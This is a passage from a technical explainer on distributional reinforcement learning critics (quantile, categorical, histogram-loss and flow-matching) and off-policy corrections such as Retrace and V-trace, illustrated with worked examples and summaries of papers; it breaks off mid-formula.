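Under the quantile regression loss, a sample above the estimate moves it up in proportion to τ, and a sample below moves it down in proportion to 1 − τ. At τ = 0.75, each sample above moves the estimate three times as far as each sample below. These movements cancel on average when three-quarters of the samples lie below the estimate, which is the definition of the 0.75 quantile. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this loss has gradients that can be estimated without bias from single samples.

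In the running example, the targets are again 1 and 10, each occurring half the time. At τ = 0.25, a target of 1 pushes the estimate down with strength 0.75 and a target of 10 pushes it up with strength 0.25, so an estimate between them moves down to 1. At τ = 0.75, the strengths are reversed and the estimate moves up to 10. Together, the two estimates reproduce the distribution exactly, including its mean and variance.

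Two quantiles, at levels 0.25 and 0.75, are too few for the wet patch, where the return from s2 is 0.9 nine times in ten and otherwise 0. Both quantiles equal 0.9, so the predicted distribution omits the fall and has a mean of 0.9 instead of the correct 0.81. A categorical critic with atoms at 0, 0.5 and 1 would keep the correct mean. QR-DQN solves this case with more quantiles. The Atari version used 200, of which 20 would equal 0, matching the one-in-ten chance of a fall. Even then, the lowest quantile is at level 0.0025, so the prediction can miss a disaster that happens less than once in 400 attempts.

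Dabney and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the Bellman update combined with this quantile approximation converges. They tested the method in a small simulated world with two rooms, wind, and a 10 per cent chance that each move would go in a random direction. They ran 1,000 simulated episodes to obtain a reference distribution, then trained 32 quantiles for 10,000 episodes, and the prediction approached the reference. This shows that the method can learn a distribution with several peaks, but the conditions were favourable because the policy was fixed and the training data came from that policy.

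### The quantile Huber loss

The gradient of the quantile loss doesn't shrink as the estimate approaches the sample. Dabney and colleagues suspected that this would hamper neural networks, so they also tried a smoother version, the quantile Huber loss. It uses a squared error for errors smaller than a threshold κ, so within that range the gradient shrinks as the estimate gets closer to the sample.

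With smoothing at κ = 1, the two estimates in the example settle at 1.33 and 9.67 instead of 1 and 10. The mean is still 5.5, but the variance falls from 20.25 to about 17.4.

The reward scale therefore matters here too, even though QR-DQN has no preset range. Suppose the builder divides all rewards by ten and leaves κ at 1. The correct values are now 0.1 and 1, and every error falls inside the squared part of the loss. The estimates settle at 0.325 and 0.775, only half as far apart as the correct values. They are now expectiles instead of quantiles, so they balance the sizes of the errors above and below rather than the number of samples. According to *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025), a newer extension of the quantile approach deliberately learns quantiles and expectiles together. It provably converges to the true distribution as the numbers of both go to infinity.

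### Any quantile on request

Implicit quantile networks (IQN) take the quantile level τ as an input instead of using a fixed list of quantiles (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018, *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*). In the example, given the state, the network should output 1 for the action at τ = 0.25 and 10 at τ = 0.75.

During training, IQN draws random quantile levels τ between 0 and 1, one set for the predictions and another for the targets, and applies the quantile Huber loss to every prediction-target pair. The network converts each τ into a longer list of numbers so that its output can vary finely with τ. *DFAC Framework* (2021), which extends IQN to teams of agents, describes this conversion. The network computes 64 cosines of different frequencies from τ and passes them through one layer, which outputs as many numbers as there are state features.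 IQN then multiplies these numbers by the state features, element by element, before the final layers.

The resolution now depends on network size and the amount of training rather than the number of outputs. But the Q-value becomes an average over randomly drawn levels, which adds noise to the choice of action. In the example, an average over eight random levels would have a standard error of about 1.6 around the true value of 5.5.

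IQN also makes cautious policies easy to define. If the agent samples quantile levels only between 0 and 0.1, it ranks actions by the average of their worst tenth of outcomes. This accounts for chance variation in outcomes, but not for prediction errors caused by missing data.

### Crossing quantiles and computing cost

Neither QR-DQN nor IQN forces the 0.25 quantile to lie below the 0.75 quantile. If a network outputs them in the wrong order, the quantiles have crossed. Crossing doesn't affect an ordinary greedy policy, because the mean of a fixed set of outputs doesn't depend on their order. It can affect a policy that uses only the outputs labelled as the lowest tenth, since those may no longer be the lowest. A builder can sort the outputs or use one of the order-enforcing variants that *Quantile Q-Learning* mentions.

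| Method | What the builder fixes | What the network learns | Main distortions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C51 | A range and evenly spaced values | The probability of each value | Added spread; returns cut off at the ends of the range |
| QR-DQN | The number of equally likely values | The values | Loss of very rare outcomes; crossing |
| IQN | How many levels to draw, and from which range | The value at any level | Noise in the mean; crossing |

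Predicting a distribution also takes more computation than predicting a mean. Bellemare and colleagues' C51 trained at roughly 75 per cent of the speed of DQN. The computation in its projection step grows in proportion to the number of atoms. The quantile loss compares every prediction with every target, so 200 quantiles require 40,000 comparisons per transition, although graphics processors handle such calculations well. In IQN, drawing fewer quantile levels reduces the number of comparisons.

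Finer resolution doesn't supply more data, and the ends of a distribution need the most. Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the error that a single update makes when it learns from a fixed dataset. For a smooth return distribution and many records, the standard error of a quantile is at most

√(τ(1 − τ)) / (f√n)

where n is the number of records for the state-action pair and f is the density of returns around that quantile. Returns are sparse in the tails, so f is small there. For a bell curve, the bound is about three times as large at the 1 per cent level as at the median, so the same accuracy takes about nine times as much data. For a pair with no records, the bound is infinite. Iwaki and Osogami respond by training ten critics and lowering each quantile in proportion to their disagreement about it.

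### Categorical critics in current robot control

C51's design is still in use, often because its loss is easier to optimise in large networks. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent critic designs for simulated robots, SimbaV2 and BRC. Both use fixed atoms, the C51 projection and cross-entropy loss. SimbaV2 adds strict normalisation of the network's features and weights, while BRC uses a large network and averages two critics. FastTD3 combines distributional critics with many parallel simulations and very large training batches.

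In SAC, the target also includes a bonus for varied behaviour, so the value range has to be wide enough to cover both the rewards and that bonus.

Zhuang and colleagues' own change is to freeze the large weight matrices in the middle of the critic at random starting values and train only a small correction to each. In a toy problem with correct target values, the ordinary, fully trainable critic had the lowest final error. With bootstrapped off-policy targets, the order reversed, and the most tightly restricted correction did best. This suggests that leaving a large critic fully trainable can make it less accurate when its targets contain its own errors. The toy problem doesn't isolate the effect of predicting a distribution.

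### Generative critics

Some newer critics generate sample returns instead of adjusting a fixed list of atoms or quantiles. Several use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a sample in small steps, or a related technique called flow matching.

Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*, argue that ordinary diffusion critics lose the shape of the return distribution under bootstrapping. Each update adds a small approximation error, and the sum of many independent errors tends towards a bell curve, which eventually hides features such as two separate peaks. Bellemare and colleagues explain the bell curves in C51 similarly. Ding and colleagues' proof assumes that the errors are independent and average zero, with γ close to 1. When a policy favours actions whose values are overestimated, the errors no longer average zero,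 so the theorem describes the loss of shape better than it describes overestimation.

The diffusion bridge critic (DBC) starts from the quantile level instead of noise. For τ = 0.75 in the running example, it starts at the number 0.75 and should end at 10, the return at that quantile. At each step, the network receives the current number, the position along the path, τ, the state and the action, and predicts the endpoint. DBC then moves the current number part of the way towards that prediction. Like IQN, DBC learns a function from quantile levels to returns, but it computes each return in several steps.

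The steps have to add up to the whole distance. If rounding the path into a few steps covers only 95 per cent of the distance, the example ends at 9.54 instead of 10, and the actor trains on a value that is too low. Ding and colleagues derive step sizes that always add up to exactly 1, and they recommend five steps. On a simulated humanoid, the average score was 5,525 with one step, 5,907 with five and 4,849 with ten. They say ten steps are unstable because the actor's training signal has to pass back through every step.

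DBC trains its critic mainly with the quantile Huber loss. It adds an anchor loss, which sorts the sampled targets and pulls the prediction directly towards the one at position τ. The anchor loss reduces noise and discourages quantile crossing, but it is slightly biased, so Ding and colleagues give it a weight of only 0.01. Performance is sensitive to this weight. On a simulated four-legged robot, the average score was 4,828 without the anchor loss, 6,501 at a weight of 0.01 and 3,947 at 0.02. Scores varied widely between runs without the anchor loss and at 0.02.

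Ding and colleagues compared DBC with six other critics on five simulated robot tasks, using a million environment steps and three random seeds per method. DBC had the highest average score on four tasks. Its lead over the next-best critic was about 12 per cent on the humanoid and 6 per cent on a two-legged walker, but less than 1 per cent on the one-legged hopper. On the fifth task, TQC, an earlier method that discards the highest quantiles, scored 13,996 to DBC's 13,788. Each score is the average of the seeds' best results, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates. Like TQC, DBC discards its highest estimates when it forms a target, so not all of its performance comes from the bridge. The agent could gather new data throughout training on all five tasks, so the results provide little evidence about learning from a fixed dataset.

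*Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) trains a critic to predict the joint distribution of the return and its slope, meaning how fast the predicted return changes as the action changes. The slope matters in continuous control because the actor improves by following it, and a critic can predict returns accurately and still have a misleading slope. The critic takes random noise as an extra input and outputs a sample return together with its slope. Training compares sets of predicted and target samples using a kernel distance, which compares how similar samples are within each set with how similar they are between the sets. The method needs no atoms, quantile levels or value range.

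Computing the targets for the slope requires knowing how a small change in the action would alter the reward and the next state. Recorded transitions don't contain this information, so Debes and Tuytelaars train a model of the environment to estimate it. Their convergence proof also requires γκ < 1, where κ grows with the sensitivity of the environment and the policy to small changes. With γ = 0.99, κ has to stay below about 1.01. If the physics makes κ larger, only a smaller γ can satisfy the condition, and that shortens the agent's planning horizon.

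## Judging what the predicted distribution adds

QR-DQN did better than the other general-purpose algorithms in the 2019 Atari benchmark, but whether that advantage would carry over to unfamiliar inputs depends on its cause. Replacing a single predicted value with a distribution simultaneously changes the loss, the output layer and what the network has to learn about each state. Researchers have traced the gains to better-behaved gradients, richer features, resistance to noisy targets and knowledge of the return's spread.

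### What each explanation would mean for unfamiliar inputs

Under a squared-error loss, the gradient grows with the error. If a critic predicts 5.5, a target of 17.2 produces a gradient more than a hundred times as large as a target of 5.6 does. Under C51's cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each output is the difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1, and a single surprising target does less damage. This makes training steadier, but the critic still learns to match its targets. If they contain an inflated value for running the machine at full speed, the critic will learn that inflated value.

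Resistance to noise has the same limit. Targets fluctuate because rewards and next states are random, and a critic that adjusts too much to each fluctuation estimates the average poorly. But averaging can't remove the error for full speed, because it is +16 at every update.

The features a distributional critic learns are a more promising candidate. An ordinary critic can represent two states identically if they have the same average return, but a distributional critic has to distinguish them if their possible outcomes differ. The features it learns also determine which familiar inputs a new input resembles, so they affect extrapolation. They could make it better or worse, because training never compares the prediction for full speed with what happens at full speed.

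C51 and QR-DQN both choose the action with the highest mean and ignore the rest of the predicted distribution, so knowing the spread can't directly explain their scores. Knowing the spread would help an agent that avoids gambles, but not on unfamiliar inputs, where the predicted spread can be as wrong as KataGo's predicted scores were.

### When both kinds of critic learn the same values

For critics stored in a table, predicting the distribution doesn't change the means. Suppose the current estimate for a state-action pair has a mean of 4, the target is a return of 1 or 10 with equal chance, and each update moves a tenth of the way to the target. The target's mean is 5.5, so an ordinary critic moves from 4 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 4.15. A categorical critic mixes nine-tenths of its old distribution with one-tenth of the target distribution, which also gives a mean of 4.15. Projecting the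 result onto fixed atoms preserves the mean as long as no return falls outside their range. The two critics' means therefore match after every update, and an agent that acts on the means behaves the same with either critic.

Lyle and colleagues proved this equivalence in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They extended it to linear critics, which compute a weighted sum of fixed features, provided the distributional version minimises the Cramér distance. In simple settings where the two kinds of learning differed, distributional learning sometimes did worse.

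The proof fails for neural networks, which learn their own features. So if a distributional critic estimates means better, the improvement must come from how a network learns from the richer target.

### Sixty Atari games from one agent's records

*An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2020) did more than any other study to improve the reputation of distributional critics in offline learning. The researchers trained DQN agents on 60 Atari games and kept all 50 million transitions from each agent. The games had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which made outcomes random. Other algorithms then learned from these records without playing the games.

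With as many training updates as the online agent, offline DQN scored lower than that agent on all but a few games, while offline QR-DQN scored higher on most. The researchers then trained for five times as long and added comparisons to separate the effects of the methods' components. In the table below, a random player scores 0 per cent and the fully trained online DQN scores 100 per cent.

| Offline algorithm | Median score | Games (of 60) where it beat online DQN |
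| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| Ensemble of DQN estimates, Adam | 111.0% | 39 |
| QR-DQN, Adam | 118.9% | 45 |
| Random ensemble mixture (REM), Adam | 123.8% | 49 |

QR-DQN leads the original DQN by 35.5 points, but it also uses Adam, a newer rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Training DQN with Adam narrows the lead by 28.5 points, so predicting quantiles accounts for at most 7 points.

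REM does better still without modelling the return distribution. Its outputs all estimate the ordinary Q-value. For each training batch, it mixes them using new random weights and uses the same weights to compute the target. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this random mixing works like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The plain ensemble, with the same outputs but no random mixing, did no better than DQN with Adam.

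QR-DQN and REM needed less data than one might expect. The researchers trained both on random subsets of the recorded episodes from five games. With 10 per cent of the data, about 5 million transitions, both roughly matched the online DQN on most of the games. With 1 per cent, performance collapsed, and the researchers also saw training diverge.

They also tried only the first 20 million frames of the record, again about 5 million transitions, from when the online agent was still playing badly. On most games, both algorithms outperformed the best policy in that data.

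QR-DQN failed in the 2019 benchmark with twice as much data as in these smaller tests, so the amount of data can't be the main reason for the difference. The benchmark's data came from a single policy, whereas a DQN agent's policy changes many times during training. The agent's record therefore shows what happens after both good and bad moves in similar positions, so fewer of the actions that the maximum might select lack supporting data. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different games and training budgets, but it suggests that the difference came from the diversity of the data rather than the critic's output format.

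Agarwal and colleagues found something similar in robot control. They recorded a million steps of a DDPG agent's training on three simulated tasks. Offline TD3, which doesn't predict a distribution, clearly outperformed both the agent that had gathered the data and an offline DDPG learner.

All the Atari scores somewhat overstate how well the offline learners would do with offline data alone. Performance started to fall after a certain number of updates, and the researchers decided when to stop training by letting the agents play, a check that would not be available in medicine.

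### The classification loss without the distribution

C51 differs from DQN both in predicting a return distribution and in training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of these differences by using a classification loss with an ordinary scalar target.

Their preferred method, HL-Gauss, is a histogram loss. It first computes the usual Q-learning target y. It then draws a bell curve centred on y and assigns each bin of a histogram the area of the curve that falls inside it:

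pᵢ = F(zᵢ + w/2) − F(zᵢ − w/2)

where zᵢ is the centre of the bin, w its width and F the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. The network learns to predict these probabilities with the cross-entropy loss, and the Q-value is their mean.

In the running example, the return is 1 or 10 with equal chance and the scalar target is 5.5. The bins are now 1 wide and centred on the whole numbers from 0 to 10. Farebrother and colleagues usually set the curve's standard deviation to 0.75 of a bin's width. They also tested "two-hot", which splits the scalar target between its two nearest bins.

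| Method | Target probabilities | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C51 | 0.5 on 1 and 0.5 on 10 | 5.5 |
| Two-hot | 0.5 on 5 and 0.5 on 6 | 5.5 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.41 each on 5 and 6, 0.09 each on 4 and 7, traces on 3 and 8 | 5.5 |

The HL-Gauss target puts almost all its probability on returns that never occur. The builder chooses the target's width, so the width carries no information about the environment. If the reward or next state varied between records, the targets would vary too and the prediction would widen. But HL-Gauss discards all randomness beyond the next state at every update, so a builder can't use its output to judge risk.

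HL-Gauss, which doesn't learn the true spread of returns, scored higher than C51 on 60 Atari games with online learning, and C51 scored higher than squared error. The order was the same offline, on 17 games with a tenth of the data that Agarwal and colleagues had collected. The offline agents used conservative Q-learning, which pushes down the estimates for actions outside the data. With prolonged offline training, performance with squared error got worse, while HL-Gauss and C51 mostly held steady. These results suggest that C51's advantage over squared error doesn't come from learning the spread.

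The advantage also held in larger networks. In an offline test with a single network playing 40 Atari games, HL-Gauss scored about 45 per cent above the best earlier result for such a network, which had used C51. On a simulated robot that picks up kitchen objects, its peak performance was 67 per cent higher than that of squared error.

Two-hot scored below squared error, so cross-entropy alone isn't enough, and spreading the target over several neighbouring bins seems to matter. The best width of the curve stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of bins, which suggests that the network benefits from learning that nearby returns are alike. The bounded outputs don't explain the gain, because a network with the same histogram output but a squared-error loss on its mean did no better than an ordinary one.

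When the researchers added random noise to the recorded rewards in offline Atari data, HL-Gauss lost performance more slowly than squared error. They also froze the features of networks trained online and learned a new policy using only a linear layer on top. Features from the cross-entropy networks supported better policies, and those from HL-Gauss supported the best. So HL-Gauss resists noise and learns richer features without modeling the return distribution.

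A test on deterministic games, with the random repetition of actions switched off, is harder to interpret because the researchers report its result in two contradictory ways. In the text, they write that HL-Gauss performed about as well as squared error, which would fit the noise explanation. In the caption of the figure that plots these results, they write that HL-Gauss outperforms squared error only under deterministic dynamics. The noisy-reward test is safer evidence because of this contradiction.

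For unfamiliar actions, the most informative test uses SARSA, which builds its target from the action recorded at the next step instead of the action with the highest estimate. On offline data, most of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error vanished under SARSA. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that classification helps partly by handling moving targets, since the action with the highest estimate keeps changing during Q-learning. But SARSA also keeps unsupported actions out of the target, so the advantage would have shrunk too if cross-entropy had been limiting the damage from those actions. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting the policy change while restricting its choices to recorded actions.

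### Flow-matching critics

Flow matching offers another way to vary the target while keeping the rest of the critic fixed. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the basic method. A network learns a velocity that carries a random starting number to a sample from the desired distribution. To train it, the program draws a starting number z and a target y, picks a random time t between 0 and 1, and computes the point

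(1 − t)z + ty

on the straight line between them. The network receives this point and t, and learns to output the velocity y − z. To make a prediction, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the learned velocity in small steps.

If the starting number is 1.5 and the target is 5.5, the velocity is 4. Four steps of length ¼ then move the number to 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and finally 5.5.

A critic of this kind can learn from a distributional target or an expected-value target. In the running example, the next state's critic produces samples of 0 and 10. The distributional target uses one sample at a time and is either 1 or 10, so the critic learns to send some starting numbers to 1 and others to 10. The expected-value target averages several samples first and is about 5.5 every time, so every starting number should end there. *floq* (2025) introduced a critic that uses the expected-value target.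 A simpler network then learns to match floq's output and guides the policy, while another training term keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour.

Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar compared the two targets in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (March 2026). They changed only floq's loss, keeping its network, number of steps and noise range the same. The four tasks come from OGBench, a collection of simulated control problems with fixed datasets.

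| Task | Success, expected-value target | Success, distributional target | Variance of predictions, expected-value | Variance of predictions, distributional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 52% | 30% | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze | 86% | 74% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Moving two cubes | 72% | 72% | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 94% | 94% | 0.3 | 2.3 |

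The higher variance shows that the distributional version learned something about the spread of returns. Its average Q-values on the dataset were close to those of the expected-value version, but it never produced a better policy, and on two tasks it produced a clearly worse one. The policy depends on how the critic ranks the actions within each state, and that ranking can be wrong even when the average Q-values are close.

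This is the cleanest test of what the distribution itself contributes to a flow-matching critic, but it is small. Floq's designers chose its settings for the expected-value loss, so the settings may favor that loss, and a distributional version with its own tuning might perform as well. Because the policy follows the mean, the test doesn't show whether the distribution's spread would help an agent that avoids risk.

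### Recovery and reusable features

Agrawalla and colleagues offer a different account of why these critics work, starting with what they call test-time recovery. During training, the network learns the right velocity at many points between noise and target, so later steps can correct earlier ones. Suppose the first step in the example overshoots to 4 instead of landing on 2.5. Three-quarters of the time and a distance of 1.5 remain, so the learned velocity there is 1.5 / 0.75 = 2. The remaining steps pass through 4.5 and 5 and still end at 5.5.

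A test of this used an outdated copy of the network, saved after 250,000 updates, for the early steps. On the cube task, success rose from 72 to 84 per cent when the first quarter of the steps used the old copy, and on a robot football task it rose from 45 to 50 per cent. On the medium humanoid maze, it fell from 98 to 43 per cent. Recovery doesn't always work, and the swings suggest that the measurements are noisy.

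Another test added zero-mean random noise to the training targets, and Floq's performance fell more slowly than an ordinary critic's. As with HL-Gauss, this is evidence of robustness to random noise, but not to targets that are wrong in the same direction every time. If the target is 17.2 when it should be 10, test-time recovery guides the prediction back to 17.2. For an untried action, the network extrapolates the velocity at every step, with no more data for the later steps than for the early ones.

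The other half of the researchers' explanation is that floq learns features that remain useful as targets change. Halfway through a run, after 500,000 updates, they froze all but the last two layers of the critic and continued training. Ordinary critics fell to almost zero success on nearly every task, while floq recovered to about its normal level on all but one. An ordinary critic with a similar layered structure also collapsed, so the structure alone doesn't provide the benefit. When they trained each of floq's steps to predict the final value instead of the velocity, performance dropped to that of an ordinary critic.

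The effect on features appeared only when the targets kept moving. With SARSA, or with targets taken from completed returns, floq's features looked much like an ordinary critic's. Farebrother and colleagues also saw the advantage of HL-Gauss fade under SARSA. Much of the success of these two quite different critics thus seems to depend on moving targets, although in both cases SARSA also removed the need to evaluate actions that weren't in the data.

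### Reported gains from distributional flow critics

*Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a flow critic that does model the full distribution. It reports an average 1.3-fold improvement in success rate over earlier methods across 62 benchmark tasks, 25 of them with camera images. Besides modeling the distribution, the method adds a second loss that resembles an ordinary Q-learning target, because the basic distributional loss barely worked on some tasks in early experiments. It also gives more weight to transitions with a high predicted variance.

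In *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an overall gain of more than 10 per cent in offline and offline-to-online learning. They argue that a policy that can represent several distinct ways to act needs an equally expressive critic. Their flow critic generates sample returns, and they use the quantile Huber loss to train a faster network to reproduce them. The policy again maximises only the mean. Replacing an ordinary critic with this pair changes the target, the loss and the network, so the gain could come from any of them.

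*FlowCritic* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses its critic in PPO, an on-policy method, and reports gains on 12 simulated robot tasks. The policy learns less from samples whose predicted returns have a wide spread relative to their mean. Dong and colleagues do nearly the reverse, training their critic harder on high-variance transitions. Zhong and colleagues want the spread to reflect both randomness in the environment and the poorer quality of estimates for unseen samples. But the critic may predict a narrow spread for an unseen state, and the policy would then learn more from it.

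One possible objection to the March 2026 result is that the distributional critic it tested was a poor one. Xu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Retimed Bellman Flows*, identify a flaw in earlier designs that use the next state's velocity as part of the target. At time t, a point on the current state's path contains the starting noise with weight 1 − t and the next state's return with weight γt. The matching point on the next state's path has weights 1 − t and t, so the two don't line up. Xu and colleagues read the next state's velocity at an earlier time instead,

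τ = γt / (1 − (1 − γ)t)

which restores the proportions. With γ = 0.9, a point halfway along the current path corresponds to about 0.474 on the next state's path. The method also draws fresh noise to generate the next return, so that the target has the right average.

On small synthetic problems with known answers, the retimed critic reduced the Wasserstein distance to the true return distribution by a factor of up to 7.7. Xu and colleagues also report better results than existing flow critics across 38 offline tasks. These results suggest that earlier distributional flow critics had room for improvement, but they do not yet show that modelling the distribution was necessary. Testing that would require comparing the retimed critic with one that predicts only the expected value and shares its other design choices. The proof that the retimed critic's target is unbiased also assumes an exact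 critic at the next state, an assumption that unsupported actions undermine.

### When theory favours learning the distribution

There is a statistical argument for distributional learning that doesn't depend on neural networks. Kaiwen Wang and colleagues made it in *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023), using costs instead of rewards. Suppose the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1. For an offline learner with N records, a standard guarantee on how much worse the learned policy is than some comparison policy shrinks roughly as √(C/N). The coefficient C measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of the episode, their distributional learner achieves

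√(CV/N) + C/N

where V is the comparison policy's expected cost. This is a small-loss bound, because it becomes much tighter when a good policy has a cost near zero. With C = 4, N = 10,000 and V = 0.01, the standard expression gives 0.02 and the small-loss expression gives 0.0024.

Intuitively, if a policy's average cost is near zero, its costs can't vary much, because they can't be negative. A learner that fits the whole distribution can use this to draw firmer conclusions from the same records. The follow-up, *More Benefits of Being Distributional* (2024), replaces V in the bound with the variance of the return. This second-order bound is tighter still, because the variance of a cost between 0 and 1 never exceeds its mean. If the return has no randomness, only the C/N term remains, which is 0.0004 in the example.

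Farebrother and colleagues see no conflict between such results and their own, because the statistical benefit is separate from the benefit of the cross-entropy loss. However, the bounds assume that the learner's family of distributions contains the result of every Bellman update it might make, which nobody can verify for a neural network. The offline learner must also be pessimistic, judging each policy by the return distribution with the highest expected cost among all those that fit the data well, which C51 and QR-DQN do not do.

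Coverage enters both terms of the bound. If the data cover the comparison policy poorly, so that C is 400 instead of 4, the small-loss expression rises to 0.06 and the standard one to 0.2. The distributional learner therefore tolerates poor coverage better. If the comparison policy uses an action that the data never contain, C is infinite and neither expression guarantees anything. In the machine example, the theory can guarantee a policy nearly as good as the best recorded speed, because the data cover that speed. The learner avoids full speed because it is pessimistic about whatever the records leave uncertain, and an ordinary critic can be pessimistic too.

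## Updating a critic from data gathered by other policies

A critic trained with a one-step target can learn from another policy's data, whether it predicts a mean or a distribution. Q(s, a) takes the first action as given, and the environment determines the reward and next state regardless of why the policy chose that action. The only later action in the target is a′, which the training program takes from the target policy instead of the recorded data. An old transition is therefore as useful as a new one, as long as the environment hasn't changed.

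One-step targets are slow, however, because information moves back one step per update. A two-step target uses two recorded rewards before it turns to the critic's own prediction:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²Q(s₂, a₂)

Here r₁ and s₂ depend on the second action, which the behaviour policy chose. Suppose the operator once drove the corridor robot down from s1 to s2 and then back up to s1. For the target policy "always go down", Q(s1, down) is 0.81, but the two-step target from this record is 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66 because it includes a detour the target policy would never make.

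### Importance weights

Let μ(a|s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) the same probability for the target policy. If X(a) is the average outcome of each action, the records average to Σ μ(a)X(a), but the critic needs Σ π(a)X(a). Multiplying each record by the ratio π/μ gives the right average:

Σ μ(a) × [π(a)/μ(a)] × X(a) = Σ π(a)X(a)

The probability of a longer sequence is the product of its action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the weight for the sequence is the product of its action ratios. Computing this weight doesn't require a model of the environment, but it does require μ, so the system that gathers the data should store the probability of each action it takes. Otherwise the builder has to estimate μ from the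 records.

These importance weights are right on average but can vary widely. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the target policy takes the first with probability 0.9, so the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. Over ten steps, a record with five of each action has a weight of 0.006, and one with ten of the favoured action has a weight of 357. The average weight is 1 and the standard deviation is about 12, so a few records dominate the estimate.

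### Retrace

Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule that limits this variation. It uses the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between a one-step target and the critic's current estimate:

δₜ = rₜ + γE_π[Q(sₜ₊₁, ·)] − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

E_π is the average over the actions the target policy might take. The multi-step target adds up these errors, with a weight c for every recorded action after the first:

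y = Q(s₀, a₀) + δ₀ + γc₁δ₁ + γ²c₁c₂δ₂ + …

In Retrace, each weight is

c = λ × min(1, π(a|s)/μ(a|s))

where λ, between 0 and 1, lets the builder shorten the returns further. Take three successive actions with ratios of 3, 3 and 0.2, and set λ to 1.

| Action | Ratio | Product of ratios | Product of Retrace weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

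Before discounting, a TD error of 10 at the second action changes the target by 90 with the unclipped product of importance ratios and by 10 with Retrace.

Clipping the weights doesn't make the critic converge to the wrong values. Each TD error already averages over the target policy's next actions, so once the critic is correct, the errors average zero after any recorded action, and smaller weights leave that average at zero. Until then, clipping biases the targets by making them rely more on the critic's inaccurate predictions. This bias fades as the critic improves.

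Munos and colleagues proved that, for a fixed target policy π, repeated exact updates converge to its Q-values whatever the behaviour policy μ, provided the weights lie between 0 and the ratio π/μ. They also proved that a critic learning from samples converges to the optimal Q-values if the target policy becomes steadily greedier, even if the behaviour policy never stops exploring. This second result assumes a table of values, data that keep returning to every state-action pair, suitably shrinking step sizes, limits on episode length, and a technical condition relating the two policies.

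### Variance, bias and speed

Smaller weights reduce variance but slow learning, because less information from later steps reaches the first step. Munos and colleagues derive a bound on how much of the critic's largest error can remain after an update. The table applies this bound to the coin-tossing example with γ = 0.9, assuming that the action probabilities are the same in every state and that each update averages over unlimited data.

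| Rule | Weight for each action | Average weight | Updates to cut the error to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step target | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Tree-backup | Target policy's probability | 0.5 | 23 |
| Retrace, λ = 1 | Ratio, at most 1 | 0.6 | 19 |
| Importance sampling | Ratio | 1 | 1 |

Importance sampling needs only one update here because unlimited data would average out its variance. With real data, that variance can make it the slowest of the four. Tree-backup, an older rule, doesn't require μ, but it makes poor use of data when the two policies agree. If both policies choose between two actions with equal probability, tree-backup's weight after ten actions is about 0.001, while Retrace's is still 1.

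A constant weight λ avoids ratios, but the convergence guarantee that Munos and colleagues cite for it holds only when the policies are close. In the coin-tossing example, that guarantee requires λ below about 0.14.

Retrace also can't raise the product of its weights again after cutting it. If the ratios are 0.2, 3 and 3, in that order, the full product climbs back to 1.8 but Retrace's stays at 0.2. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) points out that such early cuts can slow learning, and proves convergence for a broader family of rules whose weights depend on past actions. One rule that Munos and colleagues had suggested caps the running product at 1 instead of capping each weight, so in this example the product would go from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.

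Munos and colleagues trained agents on 60 Atari games using short sequences from a replay buffer. Retrace did best on 30 games and tree-backup on 15, and both learned much faster than one-step Q-learning early in training. The buffer held data from the agent's own earlier policies, so the test doesn't show how well Retrace works on data from an unrelated policy.

### V-trace and its two clipping levels

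*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) addresses a milder mismatch. It gathers data on many machines at once and trains on a central one, so the behaviour policy, which gathers the data, is usually several updates behind the target policy, which is being trained. Its critic predicts V(s), the expected return from a state, without taking an action as input. V(s) averages over the target policy's first action, but the behaviour policy chose the recorded action, so even a one-step target for V(s) needs an importance weight.

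Their rule, V-trace, clips each ratio at two levels:

ρₜ = min(ρ̄, π/μ) and cₜ = min(c̄, π/μ), with ρ̄ ≥ c̄

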